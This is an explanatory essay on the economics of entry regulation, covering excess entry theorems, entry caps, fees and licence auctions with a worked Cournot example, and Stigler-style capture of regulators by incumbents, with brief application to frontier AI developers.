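# Entry limits and licences as a remedy for excess entry, and the risk of capture by incumbents

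## Why a market can attract too many firms, and what a licence could do about it

Entry regulation is the rules that determine which firms may start selling in a market, and on what terms. The usual benchmark is free entry, where any firm may enter by paying its own set-up cost, so firms enter until the next one would lose money. In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) noted that economists have mostly presumed free entry is good for society, and showed that this presumption can fail. Free entry can attract more firms than the number that maximises welfare, which is called excess entry. Welfare here means consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, minus what they do pay) plus profits and public revenue, minus any harm to third parties.

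In theory, excess entry gives a government a reason to require firms to get a licence before they trade. Economists in a rival tradition that goes back to George Stigler's theory of regulation see such licences mainly as protection for the firms that already hold them.

### Where the waste comes from

Suppose someone is thinking of opening a fifth pharmacy in a town that has four. She must pay to fit out a shop before she sells anything, and she will do it if she expects her margin on sales to cover that cost. But most of her customers would otherwise have gone to one of the other four pharmacies. Economists use the term "business stealing" for the sales that an entrant takes from rivals and does not add to the market. The new owner counts these sales as revenue, but she has no reason to count the profit her competitors lose on them. For the town as a whole, her gain and their loss roughly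 cancel, leaving a few extra sales, a slightly lower price and the cost of another shop.

The lower price adds to total welfare only through the extra purchases it brings about. On medicines that people would have bought anyway, it just moves money from pharmacies to customers. Rasmusen (1996), in his *Review of Competition, Commitment, and Welfare by Kotaro Suzumura*, explains that one more firm reduces the loss from high prices but adds a new fixed cost, and that near the best number of firms the reduction is tiny compared with that cost.

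The waste depends on two conditions. Firms must face a set-up cost, since otherwise a fifth shop uses up nothing extra. They must also sell above marginal cost, the cost of producing the last unit, because a firm selling at marginal cost loses nothing when a rival takes a sale. Where firms take the market price as given and sell at marginal cost, Mankiw and Whinston find that free entry produces the right number of firms (leaving aside that firms come in whole numbers). As the set-up cost shrinks towards zero, the number of surplus firms can grow without limit while the welfare loss shrinks towards zero, provided that competition pushes the price down to marginal cost as more firms enter.

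A cartel does not meet that condition. Its members hold total output at the monopoly level however many of them there are, so every member after the first adds only a set-up cost. Firms keep entering until their set-up costs equal the entire monopoly profit.

### The excess entry theorems

Mankiw and Whinston's main result concerns a market in which every firm sells the same product. Many identical firms decide whether to pay a set-up cost, and those that enter then compete in a way the theorem does not specify. A planner can choose the number of firms but not their prices. Free entry brings in more firms than the planner would choose if total output rises with the number of firms, output per firm falls, and price stays above marginal cost. In one of their examples, three firms would be best but seven enter. When the number of firms must be a whole number, free entry can fall short of the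 best number, but never by more than one firm. A year later, Suzumura and Kiyono (1987), in *Entry Barriers and Economic Welfare*, compared free entry with the choices of two governments. The "first-best" government can set the number of firms and force them to price at marginal cost, while the "second-best" government can set only the number. They found that free entry brings in more firms than either government would choose.

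Product variety can reverse these results, because an entrant with a new product cannot collect as profit the full value of the choice it offers buyers. Large knowledge spillovers between firms' research can also reverse them, as Haruna and Goel (2011) found in *R&D, free entry, and social inefficiency*. However, Wang, Chao and Lee (2015), in *R&D and Social Inefficiency of Entry*, still found excess entry in a model with spillovers. An entrant's effect on its rivals' sales is more decisive. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) extends Mankiw and Whinston's conclusion to firms with limited economies of scale, and adds that too few firms enter where an entrant expands its rivals' business.

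In Mankiw and Whinston's linear example, a tax on entry, such as a licensing fee, would raise welfare, and removing existing restrictions might lower it. Suzumura was more cautious about basing policy on such results. In Bossert and Fleurbaey (2014), *An Interview with Kotaro Suzumura*, he recalled that Japanese officials and business people of the early 1980s talked constantly of "excessive competition", while younger economists trained in Western theory trusted competition to allocate resources well. He wanted his theorems to cast doubt on the habit of judging a market by its surplus alone, not to vindicate the officials. Surplus leaves out the fair treatment of participants and what Friedrich Hayek called competition's role as a discovery procedure, since competition reveals which firms are good at something and nobody knows that beforehand.

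The objection about discovery is practical as well as philosophical. As Rasmusen notes, free entry lets in firms with lower costs, whereas Suzumura's model of firms with unequal costs treats an entrant as equally likely to fall into any cost category. A regulator who closes the market after the third firm may therefore shut out the one that would have served it at the lowest cost. Rasmusen's more serious worry is that Suzumura relies throughout on the Cournot model, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Whether entry is excessive depends on how far the price falls when another firm enters, and the Cournot model's assumptions determine that fall in advance. Mankiw and Whinston do not rely on that model, but someone still has to check that their conditions hold in the market in question.

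### Harm that falls outside the market

A government may also want fewer firms in order to limit harm to people outside the market. A chemical plant that pollutes a river harms people downstream who neither own the plant nor buy from it, and more plants may mean a dirtier river. This harm works differently from the cost of a surplus pharmacy, so the two should be considered separately.

The pharmacy's set-up cost is a waste that falls on people inside the market, namely pharmacy owners and their customers. It depends almost entirely on the number of firms, so limiting that number removes it. Pollution harms people outside the market, and its amount depends on what the plants do as well as on how many there are. Two careless plants can do more damage than five careful ones. Keeping out a sixth plant could even make the river dirtier, if that plant would have been cleaner than the ones it took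 sales from. A conduct rule, such as a ceiling on discharges, acts on this harm directly because it restricts what firms do without limiting their number.

This kind of damage can occur without a set-up cost. Hattori and Yoshikawa studied rivals that share a resource on which customers' willingness to pay depends, as hotels on a bay share a beach. In one version of their model, free entry brings in too many firms and runs down the resource even when entering costs nothing. In another, entry can be excessive or insufficient. The hotels and their guests still bear the damage themselves, so this case lies between a duplicated cost and a harm to outsiders.

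The number of firms can also matter because it affects how much of the damage each one bears. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose automation shrinks the demand that all of them rely on. With N firms in the market, each bears only 1/N of the demand loss it causes, so each ignores half of that loss when there are two firms and nine-tenths when there are ten. In the model, over-automation persists under free entry once the number of firms passes a threshold, even though falling profits might be expected to drive some firms out and correct the problem. The usual tendency towards excess entry makes over-automation worse by dividing the market among more firms.

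In a setting like that, a limit on numbers would do some good, because a firm with a larger share of the market has more reason to hold back. The argument is much weaker when the victims are outsiders. A monopoly gives the sole producer on a river no new reason to be careful, because it bears none of the damage downstream unless a tax or a court makes it pay.

### Three things called a licence

In everyday speech a licence is any official permission to trade. The word covers three instruments that work quite differently.

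An entry cap fixes the number of licences, and firms without one cannot enter the market, however good they are. With taxi medallions, for example, a city issues a set number of permits, and even a driver with a spotless record and a better car cannot pick up passengers in the street until he gets one. If a regulator knows how many firms would be best, a cap will limit the market to that number, but it does not ensure that the best firms get the licences.

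An entry fee is a payment that a firm must make to the state to enter a market, with no limit on how many firms may pay. One example is a flat charge for a street trader's permit that anyone can buy. The fee is meant to be close to the loss that an entrant imposes on others, and firms then decide for themselves whether entry is still worthwhile. Because public revenue counts towards welfare, the fee is a transfer, whereas the cost of fitting out a surplus shop is a waste. In *On excessive entry in Bayes‐Cournot oligopoly*, Bisceglia, Padilla and colleagues (2024) found that when firms have private knowledge of their own costs, a positive but moderate cost of entry raises total welfare and might benefit consumers too.

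Spectrum auctions, in which governments sell mobile operators the right to use bands of radio frequency, combine an entry fee with a cap. The government fixes the number of licences on sale, and bidding sets the price that winners pay to enter.

A safety licence is given to every applicant that meets a stated standard, with no limit on numbers. An aviation authority, for example, certifies every candidate who passes its flying tests, however many pilots the country already has. The purpose is to prevent harm, and any fall in the number of entrants is a side effect.

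That side effect may still be large. An expensive test keeps out small firms much as a fee would, except that the money goes to compliance rather than to the treasury. If only the existing firms can meet the standard, the licence effectively caps the number of firms.

Some economists would instead make entry conditional on output. Kim (2001), in *Excess Entry, Entry Regulation, and Entrant's Incentive*, argued that limiting entry because of the excess entry theorem is the wrong policy, since it ignores how an entrant would respond to the regulator. A firm that needs permission to enter will produce more to get it, as long as entry remains profitable. The regulator can therefore admit any firm that commits to enough output for its entry to benefit society. However, the regulator would need to know how much output is enough, and a regulator with that knowledge could probably make a cap or a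 fee work reasonably well too.

### Incumbents, rents and capture

An incumbent is a firm already in the market when a government makes a rule. Limits on later entry tend to favour incumbents because keeping other firms out lets them earn a rent, which is profit above what they would need to stay in the market. Firms will spend resources to gain or keep a rent, for example by lobbying for an entry barrier. Economists call this spending rent-seeking.

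Rent-seeking complicates the case for a cap. Mankiw and Whinston describe a cartel in which free entry turns monopoly profit into needless set-up costs, and they compare this to Richard Posner's 1975 account of firms wasting resources in competing for monopoly positions. A cap prevents those set-up costs but leaves the profit to whoever gets the licences, and firms may spend as much on trying to get them as the cap saves.

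Capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist Reiko Aoki, in Truth on the Market's *Perspectives on Industrial Policy* (2025), urged caution over policies that overly protect incumbents, because such firms "can capture industrial policy to their advantage". By Rasmusen's account, Suzumura was fully aware that, whatever the social merits of restricting entry, the motive in practice is most likely to be the self-interest of incumbent firms and politicians. These expert judgements carry some weight, but neither measures how often capture happens.

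Regulators can also go wrong without being captured. Suzumura told Bossert and Fleurbaey about serving on a council on Japanese telecommunications reform in the mid-1980s. The officials in charge assumed that their regulation would always perform better than competition, and when he asked what Japan could learn from American experience with incentive regulation, he got no answer. This is one man's recollection, and it describes overconfidence, with no sign of pressure from the telephone companies.

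### From principle to practice

The theorems don't establish when an entry barrier that could help in principle would help in practice, because they assume a planner who knows the right number of firms and has no other aim. Evidence has to come from places where governments limited entry or stopped limiting it.

It is unclear whether such evidence applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Duplicated cost can be a concern there too. In the model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a rule that forces an incumbent to be more open can bring in a second developer but lower welfare if the newcomer's entry cost is large enough. But much of the current debate is about harm to third parties, and the American proposals that Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) list in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down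 Our Regulatory Debt* include mandatory testing before release, which is closer to a safety licence than to a cap on the number of firms.

Incumbents are already helping to write the rules. *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (Mother Jones, 2026), citing Politico, reported that Anthropic was pitching its own draft bill in Congress and had spent more on lobbying there in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The draft would let the government block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The reported terms don't limit the number of developers, and the magazine objects that the threshold is too high for the government to act, whereas entry barriers are usually criticised as too strict. Still, the lobbying would be consistent with a company that wants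 the public protected and with one that wants to choose its own regulator.

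## Economic models of entry caps, entry fees and licence auctions

The excess entry theorems show that free entry can bring in too many firms. The size of the gain from limiting entry, and who receives it, depend on the market.

Identical firms sell the same product and compete on quantity, as in the Cournot model. The price is a − Q, where Q is total yearly output and a is the lowest price at which nobody would buy. Each unit costs c to make, and each firm also pays a fixed cost F, its set-up cost expressed as a yearly charge. In this example, a − c = 10 and F = 1.

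With n firms in the market, each produces 10/(n + 1). The margin (price minus unit cost) is also 10/(n + 1), so each firm earns 100/(n + 1)² before its fixed cost. With nine firms, each earns 1, which just covers the fixed cost. A tenth firm would lose money, so free entry gives nine firms.

| Firms | Margin | Consumer surplus | Profit per firm | Total profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
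| 1 | 5.00 | 12.50 | 24.00 | 24.00 | 36.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 22.22 | 10.11 | 20.22 | 42.44 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 28.13 | 5.25 | 15.75 | 43.88 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 32.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 44.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 40.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.50 |

Welfare is highest with four firms, at 44, compared with 40.5 under free entry, when nine firms enter. It is nearly as high with two or three firms, so a regulator who aims for four and gets three loses almost nothing. But welfare is lower under a monopoly than under free entry, so a regulator who ends up with only one firm would have done better not to limit entry.

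### The rule for the best number

Consumer surplus in this market is half the square of total output. Adding profits gives welfare with n firms as ½(a − c)²[1 − 1/(n + 1)²] − nF. One more firm changes this by about (a − c)²/(n + 1)³ − F, and the best number is where that change is zero:

(n + 1)³ = (a − c)²/F

Under free entry, firms enter until profit is zero, which gives (n + 1)² = (a − c)²/F. The number of firms that maximises welfare satisfies the same equation with a cube in place of the square. If (a − c)²/F is 100, welfare is highest with 3.64 firms, but free entry produces 9.

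The extra factor of n + 1 comes from business stealing. An entrant earns (a − c)²/(n + 1)² before its fixed cost, but a fraction n/(n + 1) of that profit comes from sales its rivals would have made. In the example, a fifth firm would earn 2.78 but add only 0.61 to welfare, less than its fixed cost of 1.

The number of excess firms is a poor guide to the harm they do, because in larger markets the excess grows while the percentage loss shrinks. Mankiw and Whinston calculate that thirteen firms enter where five would be best, and twenty-six where eight would be best. They measure the loss as a share of what the market could yield if firms sold at cost and had no fixed costs. It is 7.8% when the best number is three, 5.2% when it is five and 3.8% when it is eight. In the example here, it is 3.5 out of 50, or 7%.

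### Who gains when nine firms become four

When the number of firms falls from nine to four, total output falls from 9 to 8 and the margin doubles from 1 to 2. Consumers lose 8.5, because they pay 1 more for each of the 8 units they still buy and lose 0.5 of surplus on the unit they give up. Total profit rises from zero to 12, so welfare rises by 3.5.

The gain of 3.5 also equals the 5 society saves on five fixed costs minus the 1.5 it loses because one unit that buyers valued above its cost is no longer made. Every firm that leaves makes consumers worse off, so they have good reason to oppose the cap unless they are compensated. Firms that expect to keep a licence have equally good reason to lobby for it.

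A cap of four firms also leaves welfare well below the best possible outcome. One firm selling at marginal cost would give consumers a surplus of 50 and incur a single fixed cost of 1, for welfare of 49, but the state would have to cover its loss of 1 a year. Compared with free entry, the cap achieves 3.5 of the possible 8.5 gain in welfare. It is only a second-best remedy, because it reduces duplicated fixed costs but raises prices somewhat further above marginal cost.

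### Setting an entry fee

Suppose the government charges each firm a yearly entry fee instead. A fourth firm earns 4 before its fixed cost, so it will enter if the fee is no more than 3. A fifth would earn 2.78, so it will stay out if the fee is above 1.78. Any fee between 1.78 and 3 produces four firms, the same number as the ideal cap.

Within that range the fee has no effect on the price. A firm pays the same fee however much it sells, so its output doesn't change and the margin stays at 2. The fee only affects how the profit of 12 is split between the state and the firms. At a fee just above 1.78 the state collects about 7.1 and the firms keep 4.9, while at a fee of 3 the state collects everything. Consumers lose 8.5 in either case. To compensate them fully from the revenue, the state needs a fee of at least 2.13.

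Economists often derive the best fee by treating the number of firms as if it could be a fraction. In this market, the fee should then equal the fixed cost multiplied by the best number of firms, which gives a fee of 3.64 in the example. But the number of firms must be whole, and a fee of 3.64 would keep the fourth firm out. Welfare would fall by only 0.12, but rounding could matter much more where the best number of firms is one or two.

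### Selling a fixed number of licences

A government that knows it wants four firms can also issue four licences. If it gives them away, each holder gets a rent of 3 a year. If it auctions them to a crowd of identical firms, each will bid up to 3, and the state collects the 12. The auction has the same result as the highest workable fee, but the government does not have to calculate the profits, because it learns them from the bids.

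Bidders pay more for each licence when the government sells fewer, because a licence is worth the profit its holder expects, which is higher with fewer rivals. In the table, they pay 3 for one of four licences, 5.25 for one of three, 10.11 for one of two and 24 for the only one. Total receipts also rise, from 12 with four licences to 24 with one. A finance ministry that wanted to raise as much money as possible would therefore sell a monopoly, leaving welfare at 36.5, below its level under free entry.

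Real markets needn't be so extreme. *License Auctions and Market Structure* (Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2004) cites a major investment bank's estimates for German third-generation (3G) mobile licences. The bank valued each licence at €14.75 billion in a market with six firms, €15.88 billion with five and €17.6 billion with four. The value per licence rises as the number of firms falls, as the theory predicts. But at these values the treasury would have raised €88.5 billion from six licences and only €70.4 billion from four. Whether a government seeking revenue would favour monopoly depends on how quickly profits fall with each entrant, and in the Cournot example they fall fast.

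Hoppe and colleagues advise against letting the bids determine the number of licences, because consumers don't bid. In the example, a firm would pay 24 for an exclusive licence while four firms together would pay 12, and no bid would reflect the 19.5 that consumers stand to lose from the monopoly.

A government can still let the number of suppliers depend on the bids if it weighs consumer surplus, profits and its own revenue itself. Dana and Spier (1994), in *Designing a Private Industry*, studied a government that does this to choose between one supplier, two suppliers and producing the good itself. When it cannot see the firms' costs, the best procedure licenses two firms less often, and uses government production more often, than when it can. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2003), in *The Design of an Efficient Private Industry*, explain the bias towards a single supplier. A low-cost firm is tempted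 to pose as a high-cost one so that it pays less, but it loses more by posing if that also reduces its chance of becoming the sole supplier. The government has reason to use this bias only when it values a unit of revenue above a unit of profit, for instance because other taxes do damage. Otherwise, the government in Dana and Spier's model can reach the ideal outcome.

### Incumbents who bid to keep rivals out

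When some of the bidders are already in the market, auctions fail to give licences to whoever can use them best, despite their reputation for doing so.

In the example with one firm in place and one new licence for sale, a newcomer would earn 10.11 as the second firm, so it bids no more than that. The newcomer's entry would cut the monopolist's earnings before fixed cost from 25 to 11.11, so the monopolist would pay up to 13.89 for the licence, even though it would leave it unused. The monopolist wins, and welfare stays at 36.5 instead of rising to 42.44. Hoppe and colleagues credit this result to a 1982 publication by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery.

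With two incumbents, each wants the newcomer kept out but would prefer that the other pay for it. Suppose the newcomer has to build a network from nothing, at a fixed cost of 2, which lowers its bid to 4.25. Each incumbent would lose 4.86 if the newcomer entered, so buying the licence is worthwhile, but each may hold back in the hope that the other will buy it. In Hoppe and colleagues' formula for two incumbents, the chance that both hold back and the newcomer wins is 1/(2δ − 1)², where δ is an incumbent's loss from entry divided by its net cost of winning the licence. In the example, δ is about 1.14 and the chance is about 60%.

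If the government offers two licences instead, each incumbent can buy one at 4.25. They split the cost of keeping the newcomer out, and the chance of entry falls to zero. The government doubles both the number of licences and its revenue, but ends up with less competition. The formula assumes that the two incumbents cannot agree in advance which of them will pay. If one of them reliably paid to keep the newcomer out, a single licence would not lead to entry either.

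Hoppe and colleagues apply the theory to three European auctions of 3G licences. The Netherlands had five incumbents and sold five licences, and no new firm entered. Britain had four incumbents, sold five licences and reserved the largest for a newcomer, which guaranteed entry. Germany also had four incumbents, but let the bidding decide whether there would be four, five or six licences. When only six firms remained, with total bids of 63 billion marks, the auction could have ended with a licence for each. The incumbents kept bidding for extra capacity, which would have reduced the number of licences, and then gave up. The six firms got the same licences they could have had earlier, but paid another 35 billion marks.

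Three auctions can illustrate the theory but are too few to test it well, and the German one is partly a counterexample, since two newcomers did win licences. The German auction also casts doubt on the claim that a fee leaves firms' behaviour unchanged. By 2004, Hoppe and colleagues thought it almost certain that the two newcomers could not afford to build their networks because they had spent so much on licences. A firm that can borrow freely should treat the licence fee as a sunk cost and build anyway. But if lenders won't lend more, a high fee may prevent a newcomer from using the licence it bought.

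### When firms are not equally good

So far every firm has had the same costs, so it made no difference which four got the licences. Suppose instead that one potential entrant can produce each unit for 1 less than the others. Under free entry, that firm and seven ordinary ones enter, and welfare is 43.5. Issuing only four licences raises welfare to 47.2 if the efficient firm gets one, but only to 44 if it doesn't, which removes nearly all of the cap's benefit. If the efficient firm's advantage is 2 a unit, welfare is 48.5 under free entry and still 44 under a cap that shuts that firm out. The cap then reduces welfare, even though four would be the right number of firms if all of them were ordinary.

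Giving licences away free, by lottery or to whoever applies first, risks excluding the efficient firm. An entry fee avoids this risk because the efficient firm can afford the fee more easily than any other. An auction also avoids it, provided no firm bids to keep others out. With a cost advantage of 1 per unit, the efficient firm would pay up to 6.84 for one of four licences, while an ordinary firm would pay up to 2.24.

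A large difference in costs between firms can make entry insufficient instead of excessive. Mukherjee modelled a market in which one firm commits to its output first and the rest follow. Entry in this model is always insufficient unless there are economies of scale, in which case it is excessive when the leader's cost advantage is small and insufficient when it is large.

Reserving licences for newcomers, as Britain did, guarantees entry but may let in the wrong firm. Hoppe and colleagues construct a case with three incumbents and two new licences in which an incumbent could use a licence to cut its costs and a newcomer could not. Setting one licence aside for a newcomer then adds a fourth firm but lowers welfare, unless the cost saving is tiny. They argue that a government could set licences aside well only if it knew what each possible holder would gain from one.

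### What the regulator has to know

To set a cap, the regulator has to work out the best number of firms, which requires knowing demand, unit costs and fixed costs. To set a fee, it needs to know how much the last firm it wants to admit would earn, and how much the next firm would earn if it entered too. An auction selects the firms and sets the price, but the regulator still has to decide how many licences to offer.

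Moderate errors about demand or costs reduce welfare only slightly. Suppose the regulator has designed its policy for a − c = 10 and the true figure is 14, which makes the market about twice as valuable. The best number of firms is now five, with welfare of 90.3. The old cap of four gives 90.1. A fee of 2.5, which would have produced four firms in the smaller market, now lets in six and gives 90.0. Free entry would bring in thirteen and give 84.5. Both the cap and the fee therefore achieve nearly all of the possible gain over free entry.

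Errors about how firms compete reduce welfare far more. Suppose demand and costs are unchanged, but two competing firms would cut prices until they sold at cost. Neither could then recover its fixed cost, so under free entry no second firm enters and the market stays a monopoly with welfare of 36.5. A second firm would raise welfare to 48, so the right policy is to subsidise an entrant. An entry fee would be useless or harmful. Mankiw and Whinston use a market like this to show that having one firm too few can lose up to a quarter of the potential surplus. If the firms form a cartel instead, twenty-five enter and welfare is 12.5, although one firm would be best. Demand and costs are the same in all three cases, so a regulator who had measured both perfectly could still choose the wrong policy.

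An auction may be enough to regulate entry when firms' entry costs are the only information the regulator lacks. *Designing a market structure when firms compete for the right to serve* (2005) finds that free entry is excessive in this case, and that auctioning the optimal number of licences produces the socially optimal market.

Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that this breaks down when firms have private knowledge of both their fixed cost and their unit cost. No auction or other scheme can then produce the efficient number of firms in every case. The government in effect offers a firm one payment if it is the sole supplier and another if it shares the market, and the firm picks the option that earns it more. But the efficient choice also depends on what consumers and the rival would gain or lose, and those amounts change with the firm's costs. If only one cost is hidden, a well-chosen payment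 can make the firm switch between the options at the right point. With two hidden costs, the points at which it should switch form a line, and a fixed payment cannot match all of them. The result can be too many suppliers or too few.

Jehiel and Moldovanu doubt that charging the fee after profits are known would work in practice, because firms with a fee still to pay press to renegotiate it and have less reason to run the business well in the meantime.

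The theorem rules out a perfect outcome but does not show how large the remaining errors are. The highest values in the welfare table are close together, which suggests that many of these errors would be small. The more serious mistakes are shutting out a much better firm and misjudging how firms compete.

### When the incumbent moves first

When a regulator decides on entry case by case, the incumbent can also anticipate its decisions. Kim (1997), in *Inefficiency of the Subgame Optimal Entry Regulation*, modelled an incumbent, a potential entrant and a well-meaning government that blocks entry when it would be excessive. This policy is "subgame optimal" because blocking excessive entry is the best the government can do once the entrant has applied. But the incumbent expects this and acts beforehand to make the government block the entrant, which leaves welfare lower than if the government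 had never intervened.

The government would do better to promise at the start that it will leave entry alone. That promise is hard to keep because everyone knows that, once a surplus entrant appears, turning it away would raise welfare from then on. The problem arises even though nobody in the model lobbies or bribes anyone and the government's only aim is welfare. Kim's *Limit Pricing through Entry Regulation* reaches a similar conclusion about a monopolist that could also deter the entrant on its own by keeping its price low. The monopolist gets the government to block entry instead, because that is more profitable.

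*Optimality of Entry Regulation under Incomplete Information* (Kim, 2010) later found conditions in which the incumbent's manipulation of the government does some good. The model has two periods, and the price is 10 minus total output. The incumbent's unit cost is either 0 or 2, and the government does not know which. The entrant's unit cost is 2, and its entry cost is high enough that entry benefits society only if the incumbent's unit cost is also 2. The incumbent therefore wants the government to believe its costs are low, and it can try to convince the government by charging a low price in the first period.

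A high-cost incumbent earns 16 a period as a monopolist and 7.11 after entry, so protection is worth 8.89 to it. It would give up at most that much first-period profit to get protection, so the lowest price it would charge is 3.02. A low-cost incumbent gives up only about 4 by charging 3.02 instead of its monopoly price of 5, and it protects 9. It therefore charges 3.02 while the high-cost type charges 6, which lets the government tell them apart and make the same decisions it would have made with full information. The low-cost firm's customers have also had a period of low prices.

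If the government already thinks low costs are likely, the high-cost incumbent may be able to copy the low-cost one and keep out an entrant that would have benefited society. With an entry cost of 2, this is possible when the probability of low costs exceeds about 62%. Kim calculates that welfare is still higher than under full information in most such cases, because the copying firm must also lower its first-period price. But in his model, one period of low prices is followed by only one period of protection. A monopoly that lasted for decades after a brief price cut would be much worse for society.

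The result also holds only if the incumbent's costs reveal nothing about the entrant's. If both firms use the same technology, high costs for the incumbent imply high costs for the entrant, which is a reason to refuse the licence. The incumbent then raises its price above the monopoly level to make costs look high across the industry, and consumers lose in both periods. In most industries, rivals buy similar inputs and hire from the same pool of workers, so this case seems more realistic.

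Kim's 2010 paper also considers a government that announces in advance that it will protect the incumbent if the incumbent charges no more than a stated price. If the government chooses that price well, it does at least as well as one that waits and interprets the incumbent's behaviour. A government that also controls the monopolist's prices has to set price and entry policy together, because the costs the firm reports to the price regulator also bear on the entry decision. Kim (2000) derives a joint scheme for this reason in *Incentive Monopoly Regulation with Entry*.

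### Taxes, subsidies and the rest of the economy

In the example, an output subsidy alone does not raise welfare, though a government might prefer it to a cap because a cap leaves prices above cost. A subsidy of 1 per unit attracts a tenth firm and lowers the price to cost. Consumer surplus rises to 50, but the state pays out 10, leaving welfare at 40. This is slightly less than with no policy because the extra firm adds to total fixed costs.

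The subsidy works much better when combined with a charge for entry. A subsidy of 10 per unit would lead a monopolist to sell at cost, and a licence tax of 99 would keep out a second firm and recover all but 1 of the 100 the state pays in subsidy. Welfare is then 49, the ideal. No government is likely to try something so extreme, since a small error in the tax would either leave the market with no seller or hand the firm a large sum, but the example illustrates why later work treats the two instruments together. Cato and Matsumura (2013), in *Long-Run Effects of Tax Policies in a Mixed Market*, compare a subsidy per unit, a tax on entry licences and a mixture of the two in markets where a state-owned firm competes with private ones. They find that when firms can enter freely, the best subsidy is no higher with a state-owned firm than without one. Studies that hold the number of firms fixed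 had reached a different conclusion.

All these calculations cover a single market and assume that nothing changes elsewhere. Konishi, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzumura (1990), in *Oligopolistic competition and economic welfare*, analysed entry regulation and tax-subsidy schemes in general equilibrium, which means considering all the markets in an economy together. This matters because the gain from a cap consists entirely of resources that firms no longer spend on fixed costs, and those resources are worth what they cost only if another industry uses them equally well.

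In the example, a cap of four firms frees resources that cost 5 and loses 1.5 through lower sales, so it produces a net gain if those resources are worth more than 30% of their cost elsewhere. If they move to an industry that charges well above cost, they are worth more than 5, because that industry was producing too little. If the fitters and shop assistants from the five closed firms stay unemployed, the cap may produce no gain.

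## Economic models of capture and of lobbying for entry barriers

The regulators in the previous section wanted to maximise welfare, and they made mistakes because they lacked information or because an incumbent anticipated their actions. But a government that limits entry also gives rents to the firms it admits. In the example, four free licences are worth 12 a year to the firms that get them, while welfare rises by only 3.5. How much of that welfare gain remains depends on what firms do to obtain the licences.

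### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler's central claim in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits from how the state designs and runs it. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and believed the same theory could explain them. ProMarket (2022) traces the article to a study of electric utilities in which Stigler and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers.

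In George Stigler's account, the state's special resource is its power to coerce. An industry can profit from that power in four ways: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), and legally enforced price-fixing.

Stigler asked why the American oil industry had obtained import quotas rather than a cash subsidy, which looks like the simplest form of support. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, and the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. He answered that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered refining to collect it.

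The same holds in the running example, where an output subsidy attracts a tenth firm and leaves profits at zero, while a cap of four firms gives those inside it profits of 12. An industry would prefer a subsidy to a cap only if new firms would be slow to enter even without the cap.

Stigler therefore expected every industry or occupation with enough political power to seek control of entry. He thought licensing requirements kept rivals out far more cheaply than private tactics such as low pricing. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938. In trucking, federal regulators received more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

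Entry limits alone may not protect licensed firms' profits. A trucking firm can add trucks under its existing licence, so the licensed firms could still compete their profits away unless the state also controls prices.

Politics also limits what an industry gets. Small firms have more influence in a legislature than in a market. For example, the original oil quotas let the smallest refiners import 11.4% of their daily consumption, but the largest only 3.8%. A cap set through this kind of bargaining may protect small, high-cost firms that a planner would have left out.

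### Why customers rarely stop it

Stigler accepted that consumers, who outnumber producers, would reject the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote, but they never get one. Unlike a shopper, who chooses between products one at a time, a voter chooses a representative who will decide hundreds of questions. Learning about any one of them is rarely worth the voter's effort.

Suppose each unit in the example is a million dollars and the market has two million customers. A cap of four firms then costs each customer $4.25 a year and brings each licensed firm $3 million. For most customers, the time needed to read the bill imposing the cap is worth more than $4.25. Stigler took this logic from Mancur Olson, who had argued that members of a small group have more reason to organise because each has more at stake. Members of any group are also tempted to let others pay for the campaign, which is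 easier to prevent among four firms than among two million customers.

The industry gives the political party votes and resources in return for favours. The resources include campaign contributions, fundraising work and legal business for a congressman's firm. A representative who refuses ten industries their favours will have all ten working to replace him, while few voters will reward him for any single refusal.

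However, Stigler expected campaigns by very small industries to fail unless the industry was concentrated in a thinly populated district, because campaigning has fixed costs and votes matter as well as money. This makes the theory harder to test, since small size helps a group organise but leaves it with fewer votes.

### Stigler's own tests

His first test concerned truck weight limits, which every American state had by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking business from the railways, especially on short hauls. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck serving two or more railway stations could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck serving only one station, and so not competing with the railway, could carry 14,000.

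Stigler predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers had many trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were good. He compared weight limits for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks across states. All three factors were statistically significant and had effects in the direction he predicted.

The result on roads fits the public-interest view just as well, since heavy trucks do more damage to poor roads. The other two results suggest that organised interests influenced the rules, but those interests were farmers and railways. Truckers had not acquired these limits for their own benefit, so the test supports the looser claim that organised interests influence regulation rather than the claim that industries acquire their own.

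Stigler's second test, which was closer to the question of entry, used the year in which each state first licensed various occupations. He predicted that states would license an occupation earlier where it was larger or more concentrated in big cities. Nine coefficients were statistically significant with the expected sign, but more than half were not significant, and many of those had the wrong sign. When he pooled the occupations, size had no clear effect, but concentration in big cities did. The estimate implies that a state would license an occupation about twelve years earlier if all its members lived in big cities than if none did.

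City dwellers may also know less than villagers do about the person treating or shaving them, which would give a well-meaning legislature a reason to license sooner. The data were also poor. Stigler used 1930 figures for the number and location of barbers, though fourteen states had licensed barbers by 1910.

A few of his comparisons are more telling. States with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, as one would expect if farmers organised against higher bills. Members of licensed occupations also worked less often for businesses, which have the means and motive to resist licensing. But licensed and unlicensed occupations did not differ in size or urbanisation, the two factors in his main test.

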